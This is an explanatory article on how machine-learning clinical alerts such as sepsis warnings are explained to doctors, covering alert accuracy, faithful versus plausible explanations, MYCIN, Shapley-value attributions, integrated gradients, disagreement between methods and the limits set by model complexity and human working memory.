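# Explaining Machine-Learning Predictions to Doctors: Reasons for Clinical Alerts and the Limits Set by Model Complexity

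## What a clinical alert is and why doctors ask for a reason

A clinical alert is a message that hospital software sends to staff about a particular patient. Many alerts follow a fixed rule, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. Others come from a machine-learning model, a formula that a computer has fitted to the records of past patients. These alerts warn that a patient may be about to deteriorate, for example by developing sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs of sepsis are easy to miss.

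Doctors who get such a warning usually want to know the reason for it. The reason is hard to give because the model may have combined dozens or thousands of measurements in a way that nobody wrote down.

### From the record to the alert

A clinical alert starts with the electronic patient record, which holds vital signs, laboratory results, prescriptions, orders and notes. Software turns the record into variables, which are the inputs to the model. A variable might be the latest heart rate, the change in a blood test since yesterday, or whether somebody ordered a test. The model combines the variables into an estimate of risk. If the estimate passes a threshold the hospital has set, the software sends an alert, and somebody has to respond by opening the chart, going to the bedside, ordering tests or dismissing the message.

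A widely used example is the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American records company Epic Systems. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, describe a model with 66 variables that gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and leaves the final choice to each hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another.

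The person who sees the alert may not be the doctor who acts on it. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, an early warning system for emergency departments. Nurses monitor the model's output, shown as three coloured risk categories, and pass their assessment on to the physicians. Any reason for the alert must therefore still make sense to the physician when a nurse relays it by phone.

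### How many alerts are right

Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 patients in a hospital have sepsis. The model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that 80% of the patients with sepsis set off an alert, which gives 32 true alerts and 8 missed cases. Its specificity is 90%, so 90% of the 960 patients without sepsis set off no alert. The other 10% produce 96 false alerts. Staff therefore receive 128 alerts, and one in four is correct.

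Statisticians call this last share the positive predictive value. It depends heavily on how rare the condition is. On a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same model would produce 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so about one alert in seven would be correct.

One in four is close to the best result Wong and colleagues found. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis, depending on the health system. Tuttle and colleagues tested the model at three Massachusetts hospitals without tuning it to local data. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. They consider the hourly count closer to what clinicians experience.

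Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour silence substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that, with silencing, the model was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would develop sepsis. They think this is probably because an early false alert silences the later one that would have come in time.

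The strain this puts on staff is called alert burden. It comes partly from the interruptions and partly from the habit of overriding alerts that develops in response. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding false alerts can become automatic, so that clinicians overlook the true ones. In interviews at the University of Pennsylvania for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), one clinician admitted to often clicking "no suspected sepsis" just to clear the screen. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an alert may also be dismissed because it is a duplicate or because the clinician has a sound reason to disagree, so a dismissal is not always a sign of fatigue. When three alerts in four are false,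 most dismissals are correct, but it is hard to know which ones.

### A patient, and three uses for a reason

A hypothetical patient is recovering from surgery. She is breathing fast, her blood pressure is falling, and she has raised lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The model estimates her risk of sepsis at 18%. The baseline, or average risk among the hospital's patients, is 4%. The software sends an alert because her risk is above the 15% threshold.

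Even if the estimate is accurate, about 82 of every 100 patients like her will not develop sepsis. Her estimated risk is only just over the threshold, so her alert is less likely to be right than the average alert. Her doctor has to decide what to do, and the probability alone gives little help. A reason could be useful in three ways.

Doctors ask for a reason partly to check whether the alert is right. If the interface shows that a lactate result weighed heavily, the doctor can ask whether the sample was good and whether a newer one exists. One of the Pennsylvania nurses complained of alerts set off by a small rise in heart rate when the patient had only been for a walk with a physiotherapist. The software had no record of the walk. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports similar views from 17 nurses,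 physicians and other prescribers at two hospitals that used CONCERN, a model that estimates the risk of deterioration from how nurses document their care. Clinicians wanted to see what went into a score before deciding whether to trust it.

A reason can also help a doctor decide what to do. The surgical patient might have an infection, but she could also be bleeding internally, which can likewise raise lactate, speed up breathing and lower blood pressure. Antibiotics would not treat the bleeding. A list of the variables behind the alert would not identify the cause, but it would show the doctor where to look first. Some of the clinicians who spoke to Schwartz and colleagues also wanted a recommended action for each level of risk. Others were content with a prompt to open the chart and examine the patient.

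The last use of a reason is to find faults in the model, and the people who need it for this are often developers or the hospital's data staff. CONCERN treats the frequency of nursing notes as one of its signs of trouble. A nurse objected that she writes her note once, at the end of the shift, whether or not anything has happened. A physician recalled a patient whose risk category had gone up because staff were documenting a lot for unrelated reasons. Neither could have objected without knowing what the model used. The first version of the Epic model is a more serious case because it took antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the prescription adds no new information. Wong and colleagues list this input among the possible causes of the model's poor performance.

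These uses have different requirements. A reminder that the patient's lactate is high may help her doctor decide what to do next even if the model didn't use lactate. That same reminder would then mislead anyone trying to check the alert or find a fault in the model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A prediction's explanation is the reason the interface shows for it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on software that processes language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. This distinction is still standard. For example, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on large AI models, uses it to classify evaluations of explanations.

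Suppose the alert for the surgical patient lists "raised lactate, fast breathing, falling blood pressure" as its reasons, but most of the rise from 4% to 18% came from a colleague ordering a lactate test at three in the morning. Any doctor would find the explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful. A faithful explanation would list the night-time order first. Many doctors would find that odd, but it would be more useful for checking the alert, because it would show that the alert largely reflected a colleague's worry.

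Doctors cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, or only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Their example is a program that is supposed to mark the words behind its answer, but instead marks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking markings and would make better decisions, even though the markings have nothing to do with how the program calculated its answers.

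In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia. They showed each clinician an alert for a deteriorating patient with two lists of contributing factors, which two explanation methods had produced for the same prediction. In one case, the top factor on one list matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but nothing on the other list did. The clinicians were mostly untroubled by the disagreement as long as the alert was correct, and they favoured explanations that fitted their own thinking. One senior doctor preferred a list because "it fits with my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility. The researchers chose only cases in which the model's prediction was accurate, which may partly explain the calm reaction. Conflicting lists might have mattered more with a false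 alert.

Both lists were post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure computed them after training for a model that nobody can read directly. For the surgical patient, such a procedure might alter her lactate value, see how much the model's 18% changes, and report lactate as a leading factor. The alternative is a readable model, whose whole calculation a person can follow. A hospital might give two points for raised lactate, one for fast breathing and one for falling blood pressure, and send an alert at three points or more. The surgical patient scores four, and her doctor can explain the alert by redoing the sum at the bedside.

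According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a developer's claim that a model is readable needs testing like any other claim, because researchers have called some designs readable and later doubted it. They add that a post hoc explanation must leave something out because it simplifies the model. They think a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models and patients.

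### MYCIN and the rules that experts wrote

The demand for reasons is older than machine learning in hospitals. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised on infections and the antibiotics to treat them. Its knowledge consisted of rules the team had obtained from medical experts. One rule was that if an organism is round and tests negative on the Gram stain, a standard laboratory test, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*.

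MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for finding errors, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own retrospective. Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule in use, in program code. The group then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis extended the command into two, WHY and HOW.

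Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session with MYCIN in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints its current goal, finding the organism's category, followed by the facts already established and the rule that needs the missing fact. A second WHY brings up the next goal above, finding the organism's identity. HOW works in the other direction. When the physician asks how the program established that the Gram stain was negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. MYCIN could produce these explanations because it kept a record of every goal and rule it had tried, and because all its rules were built from about 60 basic elements, each with a template for turning it into English.

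In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked next to last, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, no matter how accurate it was.

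The survey does not quite show that physicians valued explanation over accuracy. They rated each statement separately, so they never had to choose between a better explanation and a better diagnosis, and those who did not demand perfection may still have cared about accuracy. The sample was also sympathetic to medical computing. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on the subject, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied out of 149 physicians connected with Stanford. The survey does show that these physicians thought a computer consultant should explain its advice, before most of them could have used one.

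MYCIN printed the rule it had just applied, so its explanations were faithful. They also usually sounded plausible, because an expert had supplied the rules. Later systems lost this advantage. The retrospective lists persuasion as one purpose of explanation, which was a fairly safe aim when the explanation that persuaded the physician also described the calculation.

Even so, MYCIN could not explain everything. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The medical reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program could cite the rule but had no record of this reason. And if a physician wanted to know why MYCIN asked one question before another, the reason was often just the order in which somebody had typed in the rules.

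A learned model does not even have a rule written by experts. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight and adds up the results. A hospital with access to the weights could print them, but no expert chose them. The computer calculated the values that best fitted the past records. When lactate, breathing rate and blood pressure tend to change together, several ways of dividing the weight among them can predict almost equally well. The second Epic model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so it has no single weight for each variable. The effect of a raised lactate on the prediction can depend on the patient's blood pressure, age and many other variables.

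Many of the clinicians who spoke to Schwartz and colleagues still hoped for an answer like MYCIN's, naming the one value that had turned a patient's score yellow or red. Schwartz and colleagues write that many models of this type can't be simplified in this way, and that reading such an answer as a cause would be inaccurate. In a model like the second Epic one, no single rule would account for the surgical patient's extra 14 percentage points of risk. To give her doctor a reason, somebody has to decide how to divide those points among the variables.

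## How a prediction is divided among its inputs

An attribution assigns each variable a number for how much it raised or lowered a prediction. For the surgical patient, the numbers have to account for the 14 percentage points between the hospital's average risk of 4% and her own 18%. Dividing those points is difficult because raised lactate, fast breathing and falling blood pressure together raise the estimate by more than the sum of their separate effects, and it is not obvious which of them should get the extra points.

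The usual solution comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for the members of a team to share a payment they had earned together. Each member's share is the amount the payment grows when that member joins the team, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time. In a prediction, the variables are the members and the extra risk is the payment.

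### The Shapley value for one patient

Suppose the model estimates 4% when it has none of the patient's three measurements. It estimates 7% with lactate alone, 6% with breathing rate alone and 5% with blood pressure alone. It estimates 11% with lactate and breathing rate, 10% with lactate and blood pressure, and 8% with breathing rate and blood pressure. With all three it estimates 18%. The table shows how many percentage points each measurement adds in each of the six orders in which they can be added.

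| Order of joining | Lactate | Breathing rate | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, breathing, pressure | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Lactate, pressure, breathing | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Breathing, lactate, pressure | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Breathing, pressure, lactate | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Pressure, lactate, breathing | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Pressure, breathing, lactate | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **6.0** | **4.5** | **3.5** |

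Lactate adds 3 points if it joins first and 10 if it joins last, so picking any single order would be arbitrary. The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of variable $i$, $N$ is the set of all $n$ variables, $S$ is any group of variables that does not include $i$, and $|S|$ is the size of that group. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's estimate when it has only the variables in $S$, so the square bracket is how much the estimate changes when $i$ is added to $S$. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction is the share of all orders of the variables in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For lactate, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for breathing rate alone, 1/6 for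 blood pressure alone and 1/3 for the two together. Lactate's Shapley value is therefore 3/3 + 5/6 + 5/6 + 10/3 = 6.

The three values add up to exactly 14, but the measurements on their own add only 3, 2 and 1 points, or 6 in all. The other 8 points come from interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more variables together. Lactate and breathing rate together add 2 points beyond what each adds alone. Lactate and blood pressure add another 2, breathing rate and blood pressure add 1, and the last 3 appear only when all three measurements are present. The Shapley value splits each of these amounts equally among the variables involved, so lactate's share rises from 3 points to 6. A doctor who reads "lactate: 6.0" cannot tell that half of it depends on the patient's breathing and blood pressure.

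A simpler model, in which lactate always added 6 points, breathing rate 4.5 and blood pressure 3.5, would produce the same list. But if a repeat test found an ordinary lactate level, the estimate would fall to 12% in the simpler model and to 8% in the actual one.

Listing the interactions as well is rarely practical. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, point out that 100 variables form 4,950 pairs. To predict falls, they used Shapley values to search the records of 245,614 people in Scotland, and their method recommended 221 interactions. Adding these to a conventional statistical model raised the share of patient pairs it ranked in the right order from 80.5% to 81.1%.

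*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington, gave the approach its common name, SHAP. The paper proves that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum, only Shapley values have three properties. The values add up to the prediction, an absent variable gets zero, and a variable's value never falls if the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This is a good argument for averaging over all the orders, but the proof takes $v(S)$ as given. Most models cannot run with measurements missing, so someone has to choose what the model receives in their place, and each choice leads to a different answer.

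### Calculating Shapley values for many variables

Three variables form eight groups, counting the empty one. Each additional variable doubles the number, because every existing group can occur with or without it, so $n$ variables form $2^n$ groups. The 66 variables of the second Epic model form about 74 billion billion groups, far too many for software that rescores every patient every 15 minutes.

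Sampling is one way around this. The software draws some orders or groups at random, runs the model on those, and estimates the averages from the results. It works for any kind of model, but the estimates contain random error, so two runs for the same patient can give slightly different numbers.

For models made of decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values faster than the general method. A tree checks only a few variables on the way to each answer, so many groups of variables give the same result and the algorithm can handle them together. The Shapley values for a sum of trees are also the sum of the values for each tree, so the algorithm can process the trees one at a time. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) describes the amount of computation as linear for TreeSHAP and exponential for the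 general method.

An older method for trees, called Saabas after its inventor, was faster still because it used only one order, the one in which the tree checks its variables. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) both object that this breaks the consistency rule. The Saabas numbers add up correctly, but a variable's number can fall even when the model is changed to depend on that variable more.

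### Prescience, an early clinical case

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*, used Shapley values to explain predictions of hypoxaemia, a low level of oxygen in the blood. Their system, Prescience, estimated the risk that a patient under anaesthesia would have an oxygen saturation of 92% or less within the next five minutes. They trained it on minute-by-minute records of more than 50,000 operations. During surgery, the model used 3,905 variables and more than a thousand decision trees.

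Nobody could read 3,905 attributions in an operating theatre. Most of the variables were summaries of the same few signals, such as the average oxygen saturation over the last six seconds, the last minute and the last five minutes. The researchers grouped all the summaries of each signal and gave each group one Shapley value. They estimated these values by sampling, and filled in absent measurements from 20 typical cases chosen to represent the whole dataset.

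Prescience divided the log-odds of hypoxaemia, not the percentage risk. If the risk is $p$, the log-odds is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Even for the same model and patient, the choice of scale affects how much of a prediction counts as interaction. Taken one at a time, the surgical patient's three measurements account for 6 points of the 14-point rise in percentage risk, or 43%, but about 75% of the rise in log-odds. An interface that shows attributions therefore needs to state which scale it uses.

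Lundberg and his colleagues tested Prescience on recorded operations, where anaesthetists judged the risk with and without its help. They estimated that doctors who now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemia events could anticipate 30% with the system. The doctors saw the risk and the contributing factors together, so the test does not show how much the explanation helped. Five of the paper's authors also carried out the experiments, so the result is less independent than it would be with outside doctors.

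The university's announcement, *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018), said the system needed further refinement before operating rooms could use it. Its explanation method, SHAP, spread faster than the system itself. By 2026, Wang and colleagues found that SHAP was the dominant explanation method in research on predictions in anaesthesia, but no prospective trial had compared a model with explanations against the same model without them. Work on predicting low oxygen has also continued. In *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2026) predicted it in children from past records and checked the result on external data.

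### What stands in for an absent measurement

The baseline is the patient or population with which an attribution compares the prediction. The surgical patient's predicted risk is 14 points above that of the average patient in the hospital. Her surgeon may be more interested in how she differs from other people recovering from the same operation. Suppose those patients all breathe as fast as she does but have the hospital's average lactate and blood pressure. The starting risk is then 6%, and 12 points remain to explain. Lactate gets 7.5 of them, blood pressure 4.5 and breathing rate none. Both lists are correct, because fast breathing helps to explain why her risk is higher than the average patient's but not why it is higher than that of the other surgical patients.

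Correlated variables raise a harder problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the two main ways to define the value function:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

In both formulas, $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the patient's own values for the variables in $S$, $X$ is a patient drawn from the reference population, $\bar S$ is the set of absent variables, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The marginal version fills in the absent variables from any reference patient, while the conditional version uses only reference patients who match the patient on the variables in $S$. The two versions agree when the variables are independent, but measurements from one patient seldom are.

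Suppose a model uses systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure with each heartbeat, but ignores mean blood pressure, and the two are always low together. Low systolic pressure raises the model's estimate from 4% to 10%. The marginal version assigns all 6 percentage points to systolic pressure. The conditional version assigns 3 to each pressure, because knowing that the mean pressure is low is enough to infer that the systolic pressure is low too.

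The marginal version better reflects what the model computed, so it suits someone looking for a fault. But it tests the model on patients who could not exist, such as one whose mean pressure is higher than her systolic pressure. The training data contains no such patients, so the model's output for them may be strange. The conditional version avoids them, but it can attribute part of the prediction to a variable that the model never uses. Both versions are called SHAP. Prescience filled in absent values from its reference cases without matching them to the patient, while *Explainable AI for Trees* defines SHAP values by the conditional average.

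Correlation also makes attributions unstable when developers retrain a model. The model may rely on one of two similar variables after one training run and on the other after the next. Wang and his co-authors give the example of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and a measure of kidney function calculated from it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when variables are correlated, no ranking can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and place every variable above or below every other. They studied rankings of importance over a whole dataset, not for single patients, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different types of model can make the same predictions but have different SHAP attributions.

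Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their attributions and reporting ties where the order is uncertain. This gives a more stable ranking of inputs, but it no longer describes the single model that produced the alert. A hospital could avoid this mismatch by basing its alerts on the models' average prediction.

A measurement can also be missing because nobody took it, and this absence carries information. An order like the lactate test at three in the morning reflects a doctor's worry. A model that has the order as a variable will learn to use it, and an attribution that gives the order several points is faithful to the model. But if the interface combines the order and the result under the label "lactate", a doctor will assume the level is high when it may be normal.

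*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) describes a model that predicts death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. When a value is missing, the software carries the last one forward or, if there is none, enters a standard normal value, such as 86 for heart rate. A second variable records whether the value was measured. The model can therefore treat a measured heart rate of 86 differently from a filled-in one, and some of the credit for a prediction could easily go to the fact that heart rate was measured.

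### Neural networks and measurements over time

Bakumenko and his co-authors used a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations. Their network receives 76 numbers for each of 48 hours, or 3,648 in all. The TreeSHAP shortcut does not apply to neural networks, and sampling is slow with thousands of inputs, so they used integrated gradients. This method relies on the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly.

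The gradient at the patient's own values can mislead. If the estimated risk rises with lactate up to a certain level and then flattens out, a patient far above that level has a gradient of zero, even though her lactate has raised her risk a great deal. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting at a baseline $x'$ and moving in a straight line to the patient's values $x$, adding up the gradient along the way:

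$$\text{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Here $j$ is the input and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. In practice the software takes a limited number of steps, 20 in this case. With enough steps, the attributions add up to the difference between the two predictions, as Shapley values do. The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. Bakumenko and colleagues start from a record of all zeros, which stands for a patient with no measurements, a comparison few doctors would have in mind.

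The result is a grid with a number for every variable in every hour. The software keeps the largest tenth of the numbers and joins neighbouring hours into episodes, so that the reader sees one long spell of low blood pressure instead of a dozen separate readings. Prescience instead summarised each signal before passing it to the model. Its summaries are easier to read than the grid, but they show less precisely when something happened.

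A separate network in the same system reads the clinical notes, and a weighted sum combines its result with the result from the measurements. The software can therefore report exactly how much each source contributed to the final score. The median share was about 37% for the notes and 63% for the measurements. These shares don't show whether a source indicated high or low risk, so they need to appear next to the two separate risk estimates. The two sources pointed in opposite directions for about one patient in six.

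Some networks also produce attention weights as they run. These numbers control how much the network draws on each hour or word when it builds its internal summary of the record. Wang and his co-authors warn against presenting these weights as an explanation, as some clinical papers do. They cite Jain and Wallace, who showed that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. So a large weight on three in the morning does not show that anything at that hour raised the patient's risk.

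### Why an attribution is not a cause

Replacing the patient's lactate with an ordinary value lowers the model's estimate from 18% to 8%, a drop of 10 points, not the 6 that a doctor might expect from reading "Lactate: 6.0". A treatment that cleared the lactate from her blood without correcting the shortage of oxygen that caused it would change the model's estimate but leave her just as ill.

Sarpong and Commey explain that most attributions rest on associations in the data, whereas a causal effect is what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable. Interpreting an attribution as a causal effect requires assumptions about how the data were generated, which researchers rarely state and which seldom hold.

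Prescience's attributions linked small breaths from the ventilator to a higher risk of low oxygen, yet doctors often choose small breaths on purpose to protect injured lungs. They also linked higher risk to low carbon dioxide in the exhaled air, which the researchers thought might simply be a sign of a very sick patient. An anaesthetist who took either attribution as advice might change the wrong thing.

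Treatment also affects the predictions. In the records used to train Prescience, anaesthetists had intervened whenever they expected trouble. The model therefore estimates the risk of low oxygen under ordinary care, not the risk if nobody acts. A patient can have a low estimate because doctors usually treat patients like her, and withholding the treatment because of that estimate would be dangerous. Lundberg and his colleagues hoped that explanations would help anaesthetists notice when a risk estimate reflected their own actions.

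### When explanation methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 people who did this kind of work in technology and finance, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which variables ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

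The researchers then compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME, on four datasets covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. LIME makes slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that LIME's numbers do not add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so there is no easy way to check whether anything is missing.

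The methods often disagreed, and disagreement tended to grow with the number of variables and the complexity of the model. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. For photographs, SHAP and LIME agreed on about 95% of the top regions, but the scores from two methods that rated single pixels were almost uncorrelated. When 25 researchers and data scientists had to choose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of their answers they either relied on a personal rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

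The pattern seems to carry over to medical text, although none of the four datasets was medical. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares five explanation methods on a language model that sorts medical abstracts by subject. SHAP and LIME agreed more than any other pair, but their average agreement score was only 0.31. Agreement was higher when the model was more confident.

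Part of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions. Krishna and his co-authors found that the plain gradient agreed well with a smoothed version of itself and poorly with integrated gradients. This is expected, since the first two describe the effect of small changes to the patient's values and the third covers the whole distance from a baseline to the patient. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense until someone has specified the question. But two methods that estimate the same quantity can also disagree because one estimates it badly, and a doctor looking at two lists can't tell which kind of disagreement they show.

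*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare hospitals some confusion and might lead to models that are easier to explain. But agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can miss the same thing.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a whole class of methods cannot answer some questions about how a model behaves near one patient. Examples are whether the estimate would change if the patient's lactate were slightly higher, and whether it would rise or fall.

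The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also requires that the variable can take a continuous range of values around the patient's own, and that the baseline includes some values outside the small range that the user is asking about. Finally, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the patient and vary freely elsewhere, as moderately sized neural networks can.

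Under these conditions, take any two ways in which the model might behave near the patient, and any rule for telling them apart from the attributions alone. The rule's specificity and sensitivity then satisfy

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

These are the same two measures that describe an alert, applied here to a test of the model. A rule that catches 80% of the cases in which the estimate rises with lactate will also wrongly report a rise in at least 80% of the cases in which it falls, so it is no better than tossing a coin weighted to land on "rise" 80% of the time.

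A model whose only input is lactate shows why. Completeness requires lactate's attribution to equal the patient's risk minus the average risk. If her risk is 10% and the average is 4%, lactate gets 6 percentage points, whether the estimate is rising, flat or falling around her lactate level. The full proof extends this to many variables by keeping the model's behaviour near the patient fixed and changing it further away until the attribution equals any chosen number.

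The guarantee concerns the worst case over all models of a given type, and attributions might be more reliable for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against the models' behaviour. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets. The experiments did not cover decision trees, whose predictions change in steps and do not strictly meet the theorem's condition on the model, but the one-variable argument still applies to them.

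The theorem rules out using the surgical patient's Shapley values, with no other knowledge of the model, to work out what the model would do if one of her measurements changed. Those values, 6.0, 4.5 and 3.5, are still a correct division of her 14 points, given the baseline and the value function. Caraker and his co-authors mistakenly summarise the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties.

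If the model is a plain weighted sum, attributions describe its behaviour exactly. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes in the inputs. For larger changes, the user can run the model again with different inputs. A thorough search can take many runs, and Bilodeau and his co-authors estimate about 20,000 to check whether small changes in ten inputs affect a model's output. Doctors usually have much narrower questions. If the surgical patient's doctor doubts the lactate result, the software can replace it with an ordinary value and run the model once more. The estimate drops to 8%, well below the 15% threshold, so the alert depends on that one result and the test is worth repeating.

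## How much a short list of reasons leaves out

The surgical patient's estimate depends on three measurements, so an alert can list all of them. Hospital models use from six to many thousands of inputs, and an alert has room for only a few. How much the list leaves out depends on how much the unlisted inputs contribute to the estimate and how the inputs interact. Some information would be lost even on a screen of unlimited size, because people can follow only a few interacting variables at once.

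### How many variables people can combine

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested 30 academic staff and graduate students who were used to reading data. Each participant looked at bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics and completed sentences describing them. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate. In a three-way interaction, that difference would depend on a third variable, and the problems went up to five-way interactions. To make sure the harder problems were not simply longer, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same number of bars.

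Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving some things out, and so make the wrong decision.

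Short-term memory has a similar limit. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven chunks in it, where a chunk is any group of items that a person treats as one. Cowan (2001) reviewed the later evidence in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* and put the limit at about four. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit.

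Doctors can probably handle more measurements than these figures suggest, because experience lets them group several measurements into one chunk. Many would treat low blood pressure, a fast pulse and cold hands as one idea, shock. Halford's team chose unfamiliar problems to prevent this kind of grouping, as the news report *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) explains. Chunking also hides how the combined quantities relate to each other. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of a speedometer, which combines distance and time into one number. A driver who sees only that number knows the current speed but cannot work out how it depends on distance or time.

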